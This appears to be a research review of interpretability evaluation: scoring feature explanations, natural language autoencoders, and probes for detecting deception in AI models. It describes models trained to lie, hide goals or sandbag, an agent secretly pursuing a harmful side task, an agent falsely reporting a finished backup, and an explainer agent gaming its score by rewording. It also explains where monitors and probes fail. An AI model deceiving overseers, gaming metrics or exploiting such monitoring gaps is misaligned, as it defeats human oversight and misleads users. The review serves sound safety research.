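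Within the 300 explanations, simulation scores were almost uncorrelated with F1 (−0.1), but all of the simulation scores were between 0.8 and 1, and a relationship is hard to see over such a narrow range. The precision figure also depends on the sample, because GPT-3.5's list gives each word or phrase equal weight, however often people use it.

### Measuring precision at a reasonable price

Researchers use top-and-random samples to save money. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up on image models, estimates that having three people label every image for a single explanation would cost about $600.

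To reduce the number of labels needed, they use importance sampling. They favour images that strongly activate the neuron and that probably fit the explanation, according to an image model that takes little compute. They then weight each image by p/q, where p is its chance of selection in a uniform sample and q is the chance they gave it. An image that was 50 times as likely to be chosen as in a uniform sample counts for one fiftieth as much. This gave the same accuracy as uniform sampling with about a thirtieth of the labels. Choosing images by activation alone also beat uniform sampling by a wide margin. Favouring strong activations is therefore harmless if researchers correct for it afterwards, but top-and-random scoring doesn't make this correction.

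The correction can't make up for cases that are missing from the sample. If every "stop" among the test tokens activates the unit, the explanation "the word 'stop'" still gets a perfect score, whatever weights the tokens get. The simplest remedy is to draw some test cases from the tokens that the explanation picks out. Among 100 random uses of "stop", about ten would activate the unit, which is enough to show that precision is near 0.10.

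*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* avoided the heavy computation in another way, by writing explanations as patterns of tokens with gaps, which a program can check against any amount of text. One feature's pattern had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, and another's had a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05. The method works only for features that respond to simple patterns. To account for activation strength as well, the paper proposed a substitution test like the one Paulo and Belrose later ran on Pythia.

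Rare concepts are also hard to score with human raters. The raters Oikarinen and colleagues hired online were wrong about 13% of the time. If one image in 1,000 shows a lizard, a rater who looks at all of them will probably mark that one correctly, but will also wrongly mark about 130 others. Majority votes don't help enough. If 1% of images show the concept and raters make mistakes independently, two yes votes out of three are right only about 6% of the time, and three out of three about 75%. Using these probabilities as labels instead of the votes cut the number of ratings needed by a further factor of about five. A language model used as the scorer also makes mistakes, and a small error rate distorts its estimates of precision in the same way.

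### How far the scores agree

Paulo and colleagues compared five scores on 800 explanations of features, using the same texts for each. They also had people rate how well 81 explanations fit particular texts, on a four-point scale from unrelated to a full description of the activation. The table gives rank correlations, which measure how similarly two scores order the explanations.

| Score | Agreement with simulation | Agreement with people |
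|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Simulation | – | 0.60 |
| Detection | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| Embedding | 0.28 | 0.32 |

Fuzzing uses only yes-or-no answers, but its scores agree with simulation scores much better than detection scores do. Fuzzing and simulation both depend on finding the right token, while detection, surprisal and embedding scores concern whole texts. In these data, at least, agreement between scores depends more on whether they concern tokens or whole texts than on whether they involve predicting activations or distinguishing examples.

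Simulation and detection scores agree equally well with human ratings. Fuzzing scores agree better, but with only 81 explanations, the difference could be due to chance. The wording of the rating scale suggests that the raters saw only texts that activated the feature. If so, their ratings also measure only recall.

Individual disagreements are easier to interpret than the averages. For one feature, the explanation "URLs or hyperlinks containing query parameters" scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation. In the fuzzing test, the wrong marks were mostly outside web addresses, so the scorer could easily reject them. In the simulation test, the scorer had to work out which part of the address activated the feature, and the explanation didn't help. The fuzzing score would probably have been low too if the wrong marks had been on other parts of the same address.

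Another explanation, about verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The scorer recognised "is needed" when it was marked, but without the marks it couldn't identify which of the many sentences containing "is" would activate the feature. A third explanation, about words for movement or progression, scored 0.74 on embedding and 0.04 on simulation. Most of the activating texts mentioned motion, but the simulator predicted activations on the wrong words.

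### Experts with low scores

The scores may also disagree with careful human judgement. Parkhamchuk and Payne reviewed explanations from Delphi, the software library that implements EleutherAI's pipeline, for the first 50 features of an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. They rejected 19. Seven fit the range of activating texts badly, and seven described inputs when the feature was about what the model would write next. Two were wrong, and three were unclear or far too long.

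They then built an agent, a language model that could test hypotheses on texts it wrote, alter a feature and check the effect, and revise its explanation. They also had interpretability researchers explain the same features with similar tools. The three sources had these average scores on 27 features.

| Source | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
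| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

Parkhamchuk and Payne's summary compares the experts' detection score of 58% with average scores of 82% for the agent and 84% for Delphi. When the same kind of score is used for all three, the gap is smaller, but the experts still come last by 14 points.

They believe that the experts' explanations are better and that the scoring penalises them for it. For one feature, Delphi's explanation was "The phrase 'so far'", which got a detection score of 97.5%. The experts' explanation covered "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and "to" in "to date", and it got 59%. A text containing "so far" fits both explanations, and random texts seldom contain "thus far" or "to date", so hardly any of the 38-point difference can come from what the explanations cover. The scorer, Claude Haiku 4.5, must have applied the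 longer explanation badly.

Neither sampling nor the strength of activations explains this disagreement. Every automatic score also measures how well one particular model can use the explanation, and qualifications that a person would find helpful can confuse that model. Parkhamchuk and Payne lean towards another account, in which many features have no clean description and all three methods are near the highest score possible, but they call the evidence for it weak. The "so far" feature counts against this account, because the experts scored far below Delphi on it and so were not near the highest score possible.

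Selecting explanations by score can encourage rewording over investigation, as the agent's behaviour shows. On one feature it tested four theories, then rephrased its explanation 45 times in a row to gain 2%, without investigating any further. It seldom used its tool for altering features, because what it learned that way didn't raise its score. A simple script beat both the agent and Delphi by trying several styles of explanation and keeping whichever scored highest.

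## Picking out an activation versus describing it truly

Researchers can score a unit's explanation on any number of texts, because the unit has an activation on each one. A whole activation vector belongs to a single token in a single text, so its explanation needs a different test. That explanation also contains several claims, for example that the user is asking about trademark law and that a list is about to begin, and some may be true and others false.

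Natural language autoencoders write explanations of this kind and use the predictive standard as a training goal. One model learns to write explanations that another model can use to rebuild the vector.

### Training by round trip

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues begin with two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation vector h in place of a token in a fixed prompt and writes an explanation of four or five short passages. The other copy, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one that h came from. It reads the explanation, without seeing h or the original text, and produces its own vector, ĥ. The researchers scale the vectors to length 1, so that only direction matters, and train both copies to make the squared distance between them small:

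‖h − ĥ‖²

Training has two stages. In the first, a warm start, Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and guesses what a model would have to be "thinking about" at the end of each one to predict what comes next. The verbaliser learns to produce these guesses from the matching vectors, and the reconstructor learns to produce the vectors from the guesses. In the second, main stage, the verbaliser writes its own explanations and gets a higher reward the closer ĥ is to h, so it gradually shifts towards explanations that get higher rewards. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns to get closer to h from whatever the verbaliser writes.

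Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure progress by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average vector and E is an average over many vectors. FVE is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always outputting h̄, and 1 if it rebuilds every vector perfectly. FVE was about 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training.

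This goal doesn't require readable English. In some early runs without the warm start, the explanations became garbled while FVE kept rising. Training therefore keeps the warm start and adds a penalty for drifting too far from the original writing style.

Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, a less technical account of the method, justifies this goal on the grounds that there is no direct way to check what a vector encodes. The developers therefore count an explanation as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction.

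Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a text can contain enough information to pick out a vector and still describe it wrongly. They imagine an explanation that mentions words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. Those words alone might be enough to reconstruct the vector. Replacing the rest with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the reward only to the extent that the new wording changed the reconstruction ĥ. They compare this to the stick in Paris whose length once fixed what "one metre" referred to without explaining what a metre is.

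### The argument from ruling things out

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) describes the objection using referential games, in which a speaker sees something and sends a listener a message about it. The listener must rebuild what the speaker saw in a generative game, or pick the right candidate from several in a discriminative game. The autoencoder trains on a generative game, but people who use it to oversee a model are playing a discriminative one, because they want to know which of several conflicting accounts is true.

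Training never compares one account of a vector with another, so an explanation never has to rule anything out. Denamganaï conjectures that explanations trained this way will identify their vectors without separating true accounts from very similar false ones. Two accounts that differ in one claim have nearly the same wording, so a reconstructor whose output changes smoothly with wording will turn them into nearly the same vector. Accounts of different conversations differ in many places, so the reconstructor can turn them into clearly different vectors.

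A false claim does lower the reward if it moves ĥ away from h, so "never" is a little too strong. The reward rules out alternatives in proportion to how much they change the vector, regardless of how much they matter to a human reader. Researchers can measure how far one false claim moves the vector.

### The line-ups

Denamganaï tested a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 40 real conversations. The verbaliser explained a vector from near the end of each conversation. Denamganaï assumed this explanation was true and placed it among up to eight rival explanations.

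Running this many comparisons with people would have been impractical, so the reconstructor took their place. It turned each account c into a vector, and the account's score was the cosine of the angle between that vector and the real one:

score(c) = cos(ĥ(c), h)

The score is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and falls as their directions diverge. The result for a line-up is the share of rivals that score lower than the original explanation, so guessing would give 50%.

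The original explanation won all 320 comparisons against explanations of other conversations. For the harder test, another copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct edited the original to make one claim false, leaving 96–98% of the tokens unchanged. Some of these edits only swapped in a synonym, such as "advantages" for "benefits", so Denamganaï kept only those that a judge model confirmed had changed the meaning.

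| Rivals | Share beaten by the original |
|---|---|
| Explanations of other conversations | 100% |
| Fluent rivals with one false claim | 60.2% |
| One word swapped, with no deliberate change to a claim | 48–51% |

The 60.2% comes from 35 conversations and has a standard error of 6.7 percentage points. Its 95% interval runs from 47.1% to 72.8%, which includes chance. The share didn't clearly rise when rivals contained more false claims, ranging from 56% to 64% across rivals with one, two or four false claims.

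Fluent false rivals were slightly easier to reject than mechanical word swaps, although Denamganaï had expected them to be harder because they read naturally. The reconstructor may therefore respond a little to truth, but the evidence for the difference in difficulty is weak.

### From trademark to copyright

In one conversation, the original explanation contained nine claims, including that the user was asking about trademark compliance. The rival explanation differed only in replacing "trademark" with "copyright", so eight of its claims were true and one was false.

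Such a change hardly affects the reconstructor's error. On average, the rebuilt vector already misses the real one by 22 degrees. Changing one token turns it by about 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to the existing error. The two angles therefore combine roughly like the shorter sides of a right triangle, giving a total error of √(22² + 1.6²), or 22.06 degrees. A rival explanation with one false claim raised the error by 0.06 degrees on average, while an explanation of another conversation raised it by 23.86 degrees.

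The squared distance used in training is 2 − 2cos θ for two vectors of length 1 at an angle θ. At these average angles, one false claim raises the distance by about half a percent, from 0.1456 to 0.1464, while using an explanation from another conversation roughly quadruples it, to 0.61. Training on reconstruction therefore strongly favours explanations that get the conversation right, but barely favours "trademark" over "copyright".

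The rival accounts identified their vectors almost as well as the originals did. Denamganaï had the reconstructor match each account to one of the 40 vectors, and it succeeded 95.0% of the time with the originals and 94.9% with the rivals.

The verbaliser and reconstructor might instead have developed a private code during training, so that the reconstructor was reacting to the outside model's wording and not to the false claim. Denamganaï tested this by having the outside model reword explanations from 60 conversations while keeping every claim. The median rewording moved the rebuilt vector only 2.1% as far as swapping in an explanation of another conversation would have. Shuffling the original words moved it 15.2% as far, so any private code seems to involve word order, which the rivals preserve. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues likewise found that paraphrasing explanations or translating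 them into French lowered FVE only slightly.

Even so, lightly paraphrasing an account while keeping it true raised the reconstructor's error by 1.78 degrees on average, about 30 times as much as a single false claim in the original wording. A few very poor reconstructions probably account for part of that average, since 5% of the paraphrases moved the vector more than a quarter of the way to another conversation's.

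### How far the result reaches

Denamganaï tested one checkpoint of one small model with a single random seed, and 119 of the 320 places for one-claim rivals stayed empty. The interval around 60.2% is wide enough that the signal could be useless or moderately useful.

The reconstructor is also an odd substitute for a person. Someone who had just read an explanation containing the word "trademark" could easily pick the account that says "trademark". The reconstructor instead compares both accounts with the real vector, which no human reader sees. Denamganaï thinks this favours the autoencoder, because the reconstructor has extra information and trained alongside the verbaliser, so if it can't tell the accounts apart, a person presumably can't either. But a person could notice that a claim makes no sense, and Denamganaï allows that some readers might get more from the explanation than from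 the vector. The experiment is more convincing as a measurement of the training reward, which uses the same comparison.

The test assumed that the original explanation was true, but some originals may have been false, which could have lowered the result considerably. When the verbaliser's own claim was false, the line-up compared two false claims, and the original should win about half the time. If this happened in half of the comparisons, an overall rate of 60.2% would mean that true claims beat false ones about 70% of the time. Denamganaï checked that the rivals' new content was absent from the conversation, but did not check the original claims in the same way.

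Finally, a person could check every claim in these line-ups by reading the conversation. Denamganaï argues that these should be the easy cases, and that failing on them gives no reason for confidence about a model's plans or beliefs. The reconstructor could still do better on plans and beliefs if the vector encodes them more strongly than it encodes details of the input, but nobody has tested this.

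### Information that the text leaves out

The reconstructor's output may contain information about an explanation's truth that the cosine misses. Denamganaï trained a probe, a small classifier, on that output to separate original explanations from cosmetically altered ones. The probe scored 0.903, where guessing gives 0.5, and the cosine scored 0.533. The cosine evidently discards a lot of information, but the altered texts kept every claim, so the probe may have learned to recognise wording rather than truth. Denamganaï hasn't yet tried the probe on the false rivals.

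Information can also get lost earlier, when the verbaliser writes the explanation. Chalnev (2026), in *Cycle-consistent activation oracles*, independently developed nearly the same method and applied it to the open model Qwen3-8B. The explanations identified the right vector among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mainly as a sign that the round trip worked, not that the descriptions were good. For a text about Alice giving apples to Bob, the explanation kept the structure of the story but changed the details, describing Sarah giving away marbles.

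Chalnev also compared two ways of answering yes-or-no questions about a text. One used a separate probe for each question, trained on the activation vectors. In the other, GPT-5 answered from the written explanation.

| Question | Probe | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Is the text about sport? | 94.2% | 91.5% |
| Is it in the past tense? | 97.5% | 94.5% |
| Is the sentiment positive? | 88.5% | 72.5% |
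| What is the person's gender? | 81.0% | 61.3% |
| Is it in a given language? | 99.5% | 50.7% |

Chalnev suspected that the last failure came from training only on English, and a version trained on several languages reached 78.5%. The probes have an advantage throughout because each is trained to answer one specific question, while the verbaliser has to select what to mention without being given a question.

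Arithmetic gives a cleaner example. On multiplications with two-digit answers, such as 4 × 7, the verbaliser's explanations never included the exact answer in 50 attempts and mostly gave numbers like 5, 10, 12 or 15. A probe on the same vectors identified the first digit every time, so the vectors contained at least part of the answer, but the explanations omitted it.

Even if the explanation had included 28, it would have been unclear where the number came from. The verbaliser is a language model that can multiply, so it might have recovered the question from the vector and calculated the answer itself.

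### Starting from false claims

If the reward barely depends on the truth of individual claims, an autoencoder that starts with false explanations should be able to keep writing them and still rebuild the vectors well. Zhang and Turner (2026) tested this prediction on Qwen2.5-7B in *How robust are natural language autoencoders?* by changing the guesses that Claude wrote for the warm start.

The main stage of training quickly removed useless additions. When every guess ended with a demand for the destruction of Carthage, that sentence was gone within 100 steps. When Claude worked a love of Carthage into the guesses themselves, only 0.6% of explanations still mentioned the city after 200 steps. Explanations have a length limit, and these words took up space without helping the reconstructor.

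For the next version, Zhang and Turner told Claude to make every statement false but related to the text. They then had another Claude model judge whether the autoencoder's claims fitted the texts. They call a claim that fits its text "plausible", because it can be true of the text without being true of the model's computation.

| Warm start | FVE after warm start | FVE at the end | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims at the end |
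|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guesses | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False guesses | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The version that started from false guesses rebuilt vectors almost as well as the ordinary version, although more than 99% of its claims were implausible. In the ordinary version, training improved reconstruction but made the claims less plausible. The low share of plausible claims in the ordinary version also makes Denamganaï's assumption that the originals were true look doubtful, since both studies used autoencoders for the same family of small models.

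Zhang and Turner suggest two explanations. One is that a few true details account for most of the reconstruction's accuracy. Claude nearly always quoted the last token correctly, even when it invented everything else, and an autoencoder trained only on the final paragraph of each guess, which describes that token, reached an FVE of 0.67. The other is that the false claims vary with the text in a regular way. If texts about apples reliably produced claims about marbles, a reconstructor could learn to treat "marbles" as meaning apples.

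These results come from one small model and a reduced training set of 20,000 documents. The autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 made plausible claims much more often. Zhang and Turner report that 64% of its claims about themes were plausible, as were 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about details. Its FVE was 0.61, lower than that of either small autoencoder, so FVE is a poor guide to which autoencoder's claims to believe.

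The success at identifying vectors may come simply from summarising the text. According to Denamganaï, Anurin's *Natural language autoencoders are summarizers, but do they have to be?* (2026) found that the openly released autoencoders mostly summarise the text they were given, often with invented quotations. One model's reconstructor could even use explanations written by another model's verbaliser, though this lost roughly 20–60% of the improvement from the main stage of training. A rough summary is enough to tell 40 unrelated conversations apart, even if the verbaliser reports only their topics.

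Activation oracles, which answer questions about a vector, have similar problems. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the oracles' answers were often too vague to disprove, and that they confidently made things up when pushed to be specific. Many of their apparent successes came from paraphrasing nearby text.

### What the developers found useful

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves reported that their autoencoder invents details. Given a text about Korean historical records, for example, it named a particular chronicle that the text didn't mention. They also deleted single claims and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting a true claim did more harm on average than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text did more harm than deleting an unrelated one. Both trends were noisy, and the researchers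 concluded that the reconstructor is only a weak check on individual claims, which agrees well with Denamganaï's 60.2%.

Šekrst and Geld read the same ordering as evidence that the reconstructor responds to closeness in meaning, and that true claims do best only because they are usually the closest. They also point out that the rate of false claims stayed flat during training, though it should have fallen if training rewarded truth.

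The developers argue for the method by citing what it helped them discover. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The explanations mentioned the other language long before the model switched to it, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They then found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language. No single explanation had to be reliable, because the same theme kept recurring and the researchers could check the data.

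In another case, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on it. A separate method, which traces how features influence the output, supported this account.

The developers also edited explanations and used the reconstructor to turn the edits into changes to the model. When Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", they replaced the rabbit-related words in the explanation with mouse-related ones, rebuilt a vector from each version and added the difference to the model's state. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" instead, but only about half the time. In another test, the model's instructions said that even numbers earned a reward, but a user asked for an odd number. Changing "reward" to "penalty"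 in the explanation, and applying the difference in a similar way, made the model more likely to give the user an odd number.

Here the words in an explanation clearly correspond to something the model uses. Šekrst and Geld accept this but argue that an edit to "penalty" would have the same effect whether the vector held a belief about rewards, a copy of the instructions or a leaning towards a certain answer. The edits also changed a theme that ran through the whole explanation, so we can't learn from them whether to trust a detail that appears once.

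Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading explanations for themes, giving more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring tokens, and confirming important conclusions by other means. This advice fits the evidence well, but it is hardest to follow when an explanation concerns something like a concealed aim, because there may be no independent way to check it.

### Changing the reward

If reconstruction gives too little reason to get details right, researchers could reward the details directly. Denamganaï proposes adding a discriminative term to the training. In its usual form, this is

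loss = max(0, γ − s(true) + s(best false))

where s is the listener's score for an account and γ is a margin that the researchers choose. The loss is zero only if the true account beats every false one by at least γ. At the average angles above, the original explanation scores 0.9272 and a rival with one false claim scores 0.9268. With a margin of 0.01, the loss would be 0.0096, nearly as large as if the two had tied, so training would push hard to separate "trademark" from "copyright".

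Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) have already trained a model with a different reward for details in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*. The model tries to reconstruct the source text from an activation vector. Another model then answers questions about the text's gist and details using only the reconstruction. The reward combines the scores for these answers with an F1 score for names and numbers. If the source mentions Carl Reiner and 2002 and the reconstruction mentions Carl Reiner and 2003, precision, recall and F1 are all one half. Leaving out both the name and the year would give an F1 of zero, so the model can't do well on this score by being vague.

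On vectors from Llama-3.1-8B, the best version of the method scored 0.62 on questions about gist and 0.62 on questions about details. The strongest earlier method tested scored 0.45 and 0.53. The comparison didn't include a natural language autoencoder. The best version's text also became repetitive, with repeats making up at least half of the four-word sequences in 37% of its outputs.

Both proposals require someone to know which claims are true. Zhao and colleagues check claims against the source text, so their reward can correct a wrong name or date, but not a wrong description of a belief or plan that the text never mentions. Reconstruction doesn't require knowing which claims are true, which is why the developers chose it.

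## Which standard serves auditing for deception

Suppose an AI agent tells a user that a backup has finished when it failed. The agent may be lying, but it may instead have misread a log file, be writing lines for a character who lies, or suspect that the exchange is a test and that there is no real backup. An auditor has to tell deception apart from these other explanations.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the model believes it is false. A model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green may be lying, but it may also believe the claim or repeat the sentence by reflex.

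An auditor can sometimes test for deception without considering the agent's beliefs. The benchmark *AgentDecept* (2026) tests only whether an agent's report materially misleads the user, and it checks each claim against the record of what the agent did. An agent that fails and reports the failure isn't deceptive. But because this definition ignores intent, it could count the misread log file as deception.

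An auditor who cares about intent seems to need the discriminative standard, applied to innocent cases that resemble deception. If a feature is explained as "the speaker is lying", how strongly it activates on a lie matters less than whether it stays inactive during honest mistakes, crime novels and cases where the model suspects it is being tested. Comparing lies with random texts would be a poor test, because a feature for the topic of lying would pass it too.

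### One transcript in 10,000

Separating the right cases from the wrong ones is not enough if the right cases are very rare. Suppose one transcript in 10,000 is deceptive and a detector is right 95% of the time on both kinds. A million transcripts would give these results:

| | Deceptive | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | 100 | 999,900 |
| Alarms | 95 | 49,995 |

Only 95 of the 50,090 alarms are real, or about 0.2%. In general, the share of real alarms is

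bt / [bt + (1 − b)f]

where b is the share of transcripts that are deceptive, t is the share of deceptive transcripts that the detector flags, and f is the share of honest ones that it flags, known as the false-positive rate. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could flag only about one honest transcript in 10,500.

As with rare features, balanced accuracy hides this problem, since the detector still scores 0.95. AUC, the chance that a random deceptive transcript scores above a random honest one, can mislead in the same way. If 0.1% of honest transcripts score above every deceptive one and the rest score below them all, the AUC is 0.999, but an auditor who catches all 100 deceptive transcripts also gets about 1,000 false alarms.

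A detector like this can still help decide what to examine more closely. If a second check were also right 95% of the time and made its mistakes independently, about 3.5% of the transcripts flagged by both would be deceptive, and a third check would raise this to about 41%. But the mistakes probably wouldn't be independent, because if one detector wrongly flags a crime novel, the next is likely to flag it too. Near misses therefore matter even when they are rare, because they are the false alarms most likely to remain after repeated checks.

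The base rate also depends on what the auditor is doing. Someone who monitors everyday traffic might see roughly one lie in 10,000 answers. Someone who suspects a model of hiding a particular goal can question it about that goal, provided they know what to ask. If half of the answers are lies, 95% of the same detector's alarms are correct.

### Probes for deception

Most detectors of this kind are linear probes. A linear probe takes an activation vector h and computes

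p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where researchers fit the weights w and the offset b to examples of honest and deceptive text. The probe yields one number per input, as a feature does, and "deception" serves as its explanation. The difference is that researchers choose the explanation first and then look for a direction that fits it.

The best-known results come from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), who trained probes on simple pairs of honest and deceptive text. Denamganaï reports that these probes separated honest from deceptive responses by the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 with AUCs between 0.96 and 0.999. But the probes also partly responded to scenarios that were merely about deception, as in the crime-novel example.

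The team also reported catching at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-positive rate. Cooney and colleagues replicated the work and found a discrepancy in how the released code set the threshold. Correcting it lowered the detection rate to 73.2%. If one transcript in 10,000 were deceptive, fewer than 1% of alarms would be real at either detection rate.

There may also be no single direction for deception. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, trained probes on deceptive and honest arguments, and the probes exceeded 90% accuracy on the best models. They then repeatedly removed the directions they had found from the activation vectors and looked for more. They found about 20 directions that encoded deception in a 3-billion-parameter model and nearly 100 in two larger ones. The count alone doesn't show whether these represent different kinds of deception or many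 copies of the same information. If they represent different kinds, a feature labelled "lying" might respond only to lies and still miss most of them.

### What activations can add

An auditor who has the transcript may gain little from a probe. Denamganaï reports that Parrack and colleagues (2025) measured how much a monitor improved when it received a probe's scores as well as the text. The gain was small, and it was negative on the one dataset where the visible text was enough to determine whether a statement was true. Kretschmar and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on seven kinds of lie in a benchmark called Liars' Bench. Every detector did worst where the transcript alone couldn't reveal the lie.

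Together these results are awkward for probes, which added little where the text was enough and struggled where it wasn't. Denamganaï offers a principle that says where an advantage is possible. Let x be whatever the monitor reads, such as a transcript or an activation vector. The claims that x settles are

A(x) = the claims that are true of every computation that could have produced x

A monitor that reads both the transcript and the activations can settle every claim that the transcript alone settles, so the activations can help only with claims that the transcript leaves open. If the log file in the transcript shows that the backup failed, activations add nothing on that point, but they might show whether the model believed the backup had succeeded. A monitor that reads only activations could do worse than one that reads only the transcript, because activations may leave out details of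 the text.

This principle applies to ideal readers. A real monitor may overlook something in a long transcript that a probe detects easily, so activations could help in practice even when the text contains enough information to determine whether the model is being deceptive.

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) tested probes on agents secretly instructed to carry out a harmful side task. Their best probes reached an AUC of 98.7% on one benchmark, compared with 97.7% for the best language model that read only the agent's actions. The gap was wider at a 1% false-positive rate. On the agent with the largest difference, one type of probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the side task began than the text monitors did. However, the text monitors couldn't see the agent's system prompt or reasoning, and the agent's activations could reflect both.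 The probes' advantage may therefore come as much from information the monitors weren't given as from evidence they missed in the text they read.

### Lies that the transcript can't show

To test a detector on claims that can't be settled from the transcript, researchers need models whose beliefs they already know. They usually train these models themselves and call them model organisms, after the animals biologists breed for experiments.

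Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of model organisms and found limited evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. They then trained 13 of their own. One secretly believes that the user is female. When asked for a French translation of a sentence about visiting a bakery, it uses feminine verb forms, but if the user asks directly, it denies knowing the user's gender. The researchers kept only answers where the belief appeared in the model's written reasoning, which most of the detectors were not given.

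Detectors that had worked on models told to lie mostly failed on models trained to lie. The table gives median balanced accuracy, where 0.50 is chance.

| Detector | Told to lie | Trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Pattern of replies to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained models, but this comparison favours it because the researchers had selected lies that the reasoning revealed. The probe on the answer still ranked many lies above honest answers (AUC 0.75), but the threshold the researchers had set on ordinary chat no longer separated the two.

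Four months later, Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results on seven of the same kinds of organism and an eighth of their own. They trained probes on up to 152,980 transcripts. About half contained a falsehood, usually one that the transcript itself exposes, and the rest were honest. Their most flexible probe reads several layers and many tokens at once. They also built a contrast into the score. After the model's answer, they add the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and run the model twice, once with the reply "Yes" and once with "No". If the answer was a lie, "Yes" is a second lie and "No" is a confession. The score is

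score = probe("Yes") − probe("No")

Anything that raises the probe's output whatever the reply, such as a conversation about crime, should largely cancel out.

In their clearest demonstration, two organisms gave the same denial of the same hidden goal, but only one was lying. The researchers removed the reasoning, so no reader could have told the two apart from the text, but the probe caught 94% of the lies at a 3% false-positive rate. The AUC was above 90% for five of the eight organisms, 81% and 83% for the two with a secret belief about the user's gender, and 63% for the one that deliberately fails at mathematics.

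These results are strong for the claims that matter most, but the researchers kept only lies that a monitor had recognised from the model's reasoning, so beliefs that are never expressed in words remain untested. The probe's median AUC was 90.8%, compared with 91.3% for a much simpler method that compares the probabilities the model gives to admitting and to denying the lie. In this experiment, an auditor could have done about as well with the model's output probabilities as with a probe inside it.

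The researchers attribute the 63% to the model, not the probe. They argue that the organism doesn't necessarily believe that it is sandbagging unless the context contains an example of sandbagging. With an example, the AUC rose to 93%. Activation oracles provided some independent support for this argument. Without such support, it would be risky, because any miss by the probe could count as proof that the model believed what it said.

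Their eighth organism raises the same difficulty. If the system prompt says that the user is a business customer, the model steers users who ask about renting computer chips towards a fictional company and denies doing so. For customers on the free tier, it behaves like the original model. The probe caught 94% of the denials to business customers at a 2% false-positive rate, but only 2% of the denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model's free-tier persona may sincerely "believe" that it doesn't have the goal of promoting the company. If so, the probe was right not to flag those denials, but an auditor who tested only the free tier would have cleared a model with a hidden agenda.

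None of these experiments used a situation that the model suspected was a test as the near miss. Cooney and colleagues say that models' awareness of being evaluated is one obstacle to any confident claim about what a model believes.

### Forced choices, and whose knowledge they reveal

StateWitness, a tool from Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), uses a similar contrast with a model that answers questions about activations. According to Denamganaï, it reads a model's internal states and scores a question about deception by the margin between two forced choices:

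margin = score(the statement is true) − score(the statement is false)

Exactly one of these options is correct, so each serves as the reference for the other. This wouldn't work with "the user is asking about trademark" and "the user is asking about copyright", since both could be false. A forced choice also avoids much of the vagueness that makes activation oracles' free-form answers hard to disprove. The base-rate problem remains, because an auditor who monitors many transcripts still has to decide how large a margin justifies an alarm.

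A clear answer may also reflect what the verbaliser knows and not what the audited model knows, because a verbaliser is itself a language model. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two methods for turning activations into words. They used standard questions, such as which currency a country uses, and compared the results with those of a verbaliser that received the original text and no activations. For Llama 3.1 8B, the better method and the text-only comparison both averaged 0.64. For another model of the same size, the text-only comparison scored higher, at 0.68 to 0.61. Success on these questions is therefore no evidence that a verbaliser has learned anything from the activations.

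Li and colleagues then taught a model, but not the verbaliser, facts about invented people. When a person's country matched what the name suggested, the better method named it correctly 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the countries among the names, this fell to 3%, and with entirely fictional names and countries it was zero. The verbaliser had apparently been guessing from the names. In the reverse experiment, only the verbaliser learned the facts, so a faithful report of the other model's knowledge would have contained none of them. The better method still gave the "right" answer 12–45% of the time, depending on the question.

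An auditor who asks a verbaliser what a model is hiding could likewise get a description of what models in general tend to hide. The same could happen with a natural language autoencoder, because its verbaliser starts as a copy of the model under study. However, Li and colleagues tested only two methods, on small models, and Denamganaï cites work in which activation oracles recovered secrets that a model had learned in training and that never appeared in the conversation.

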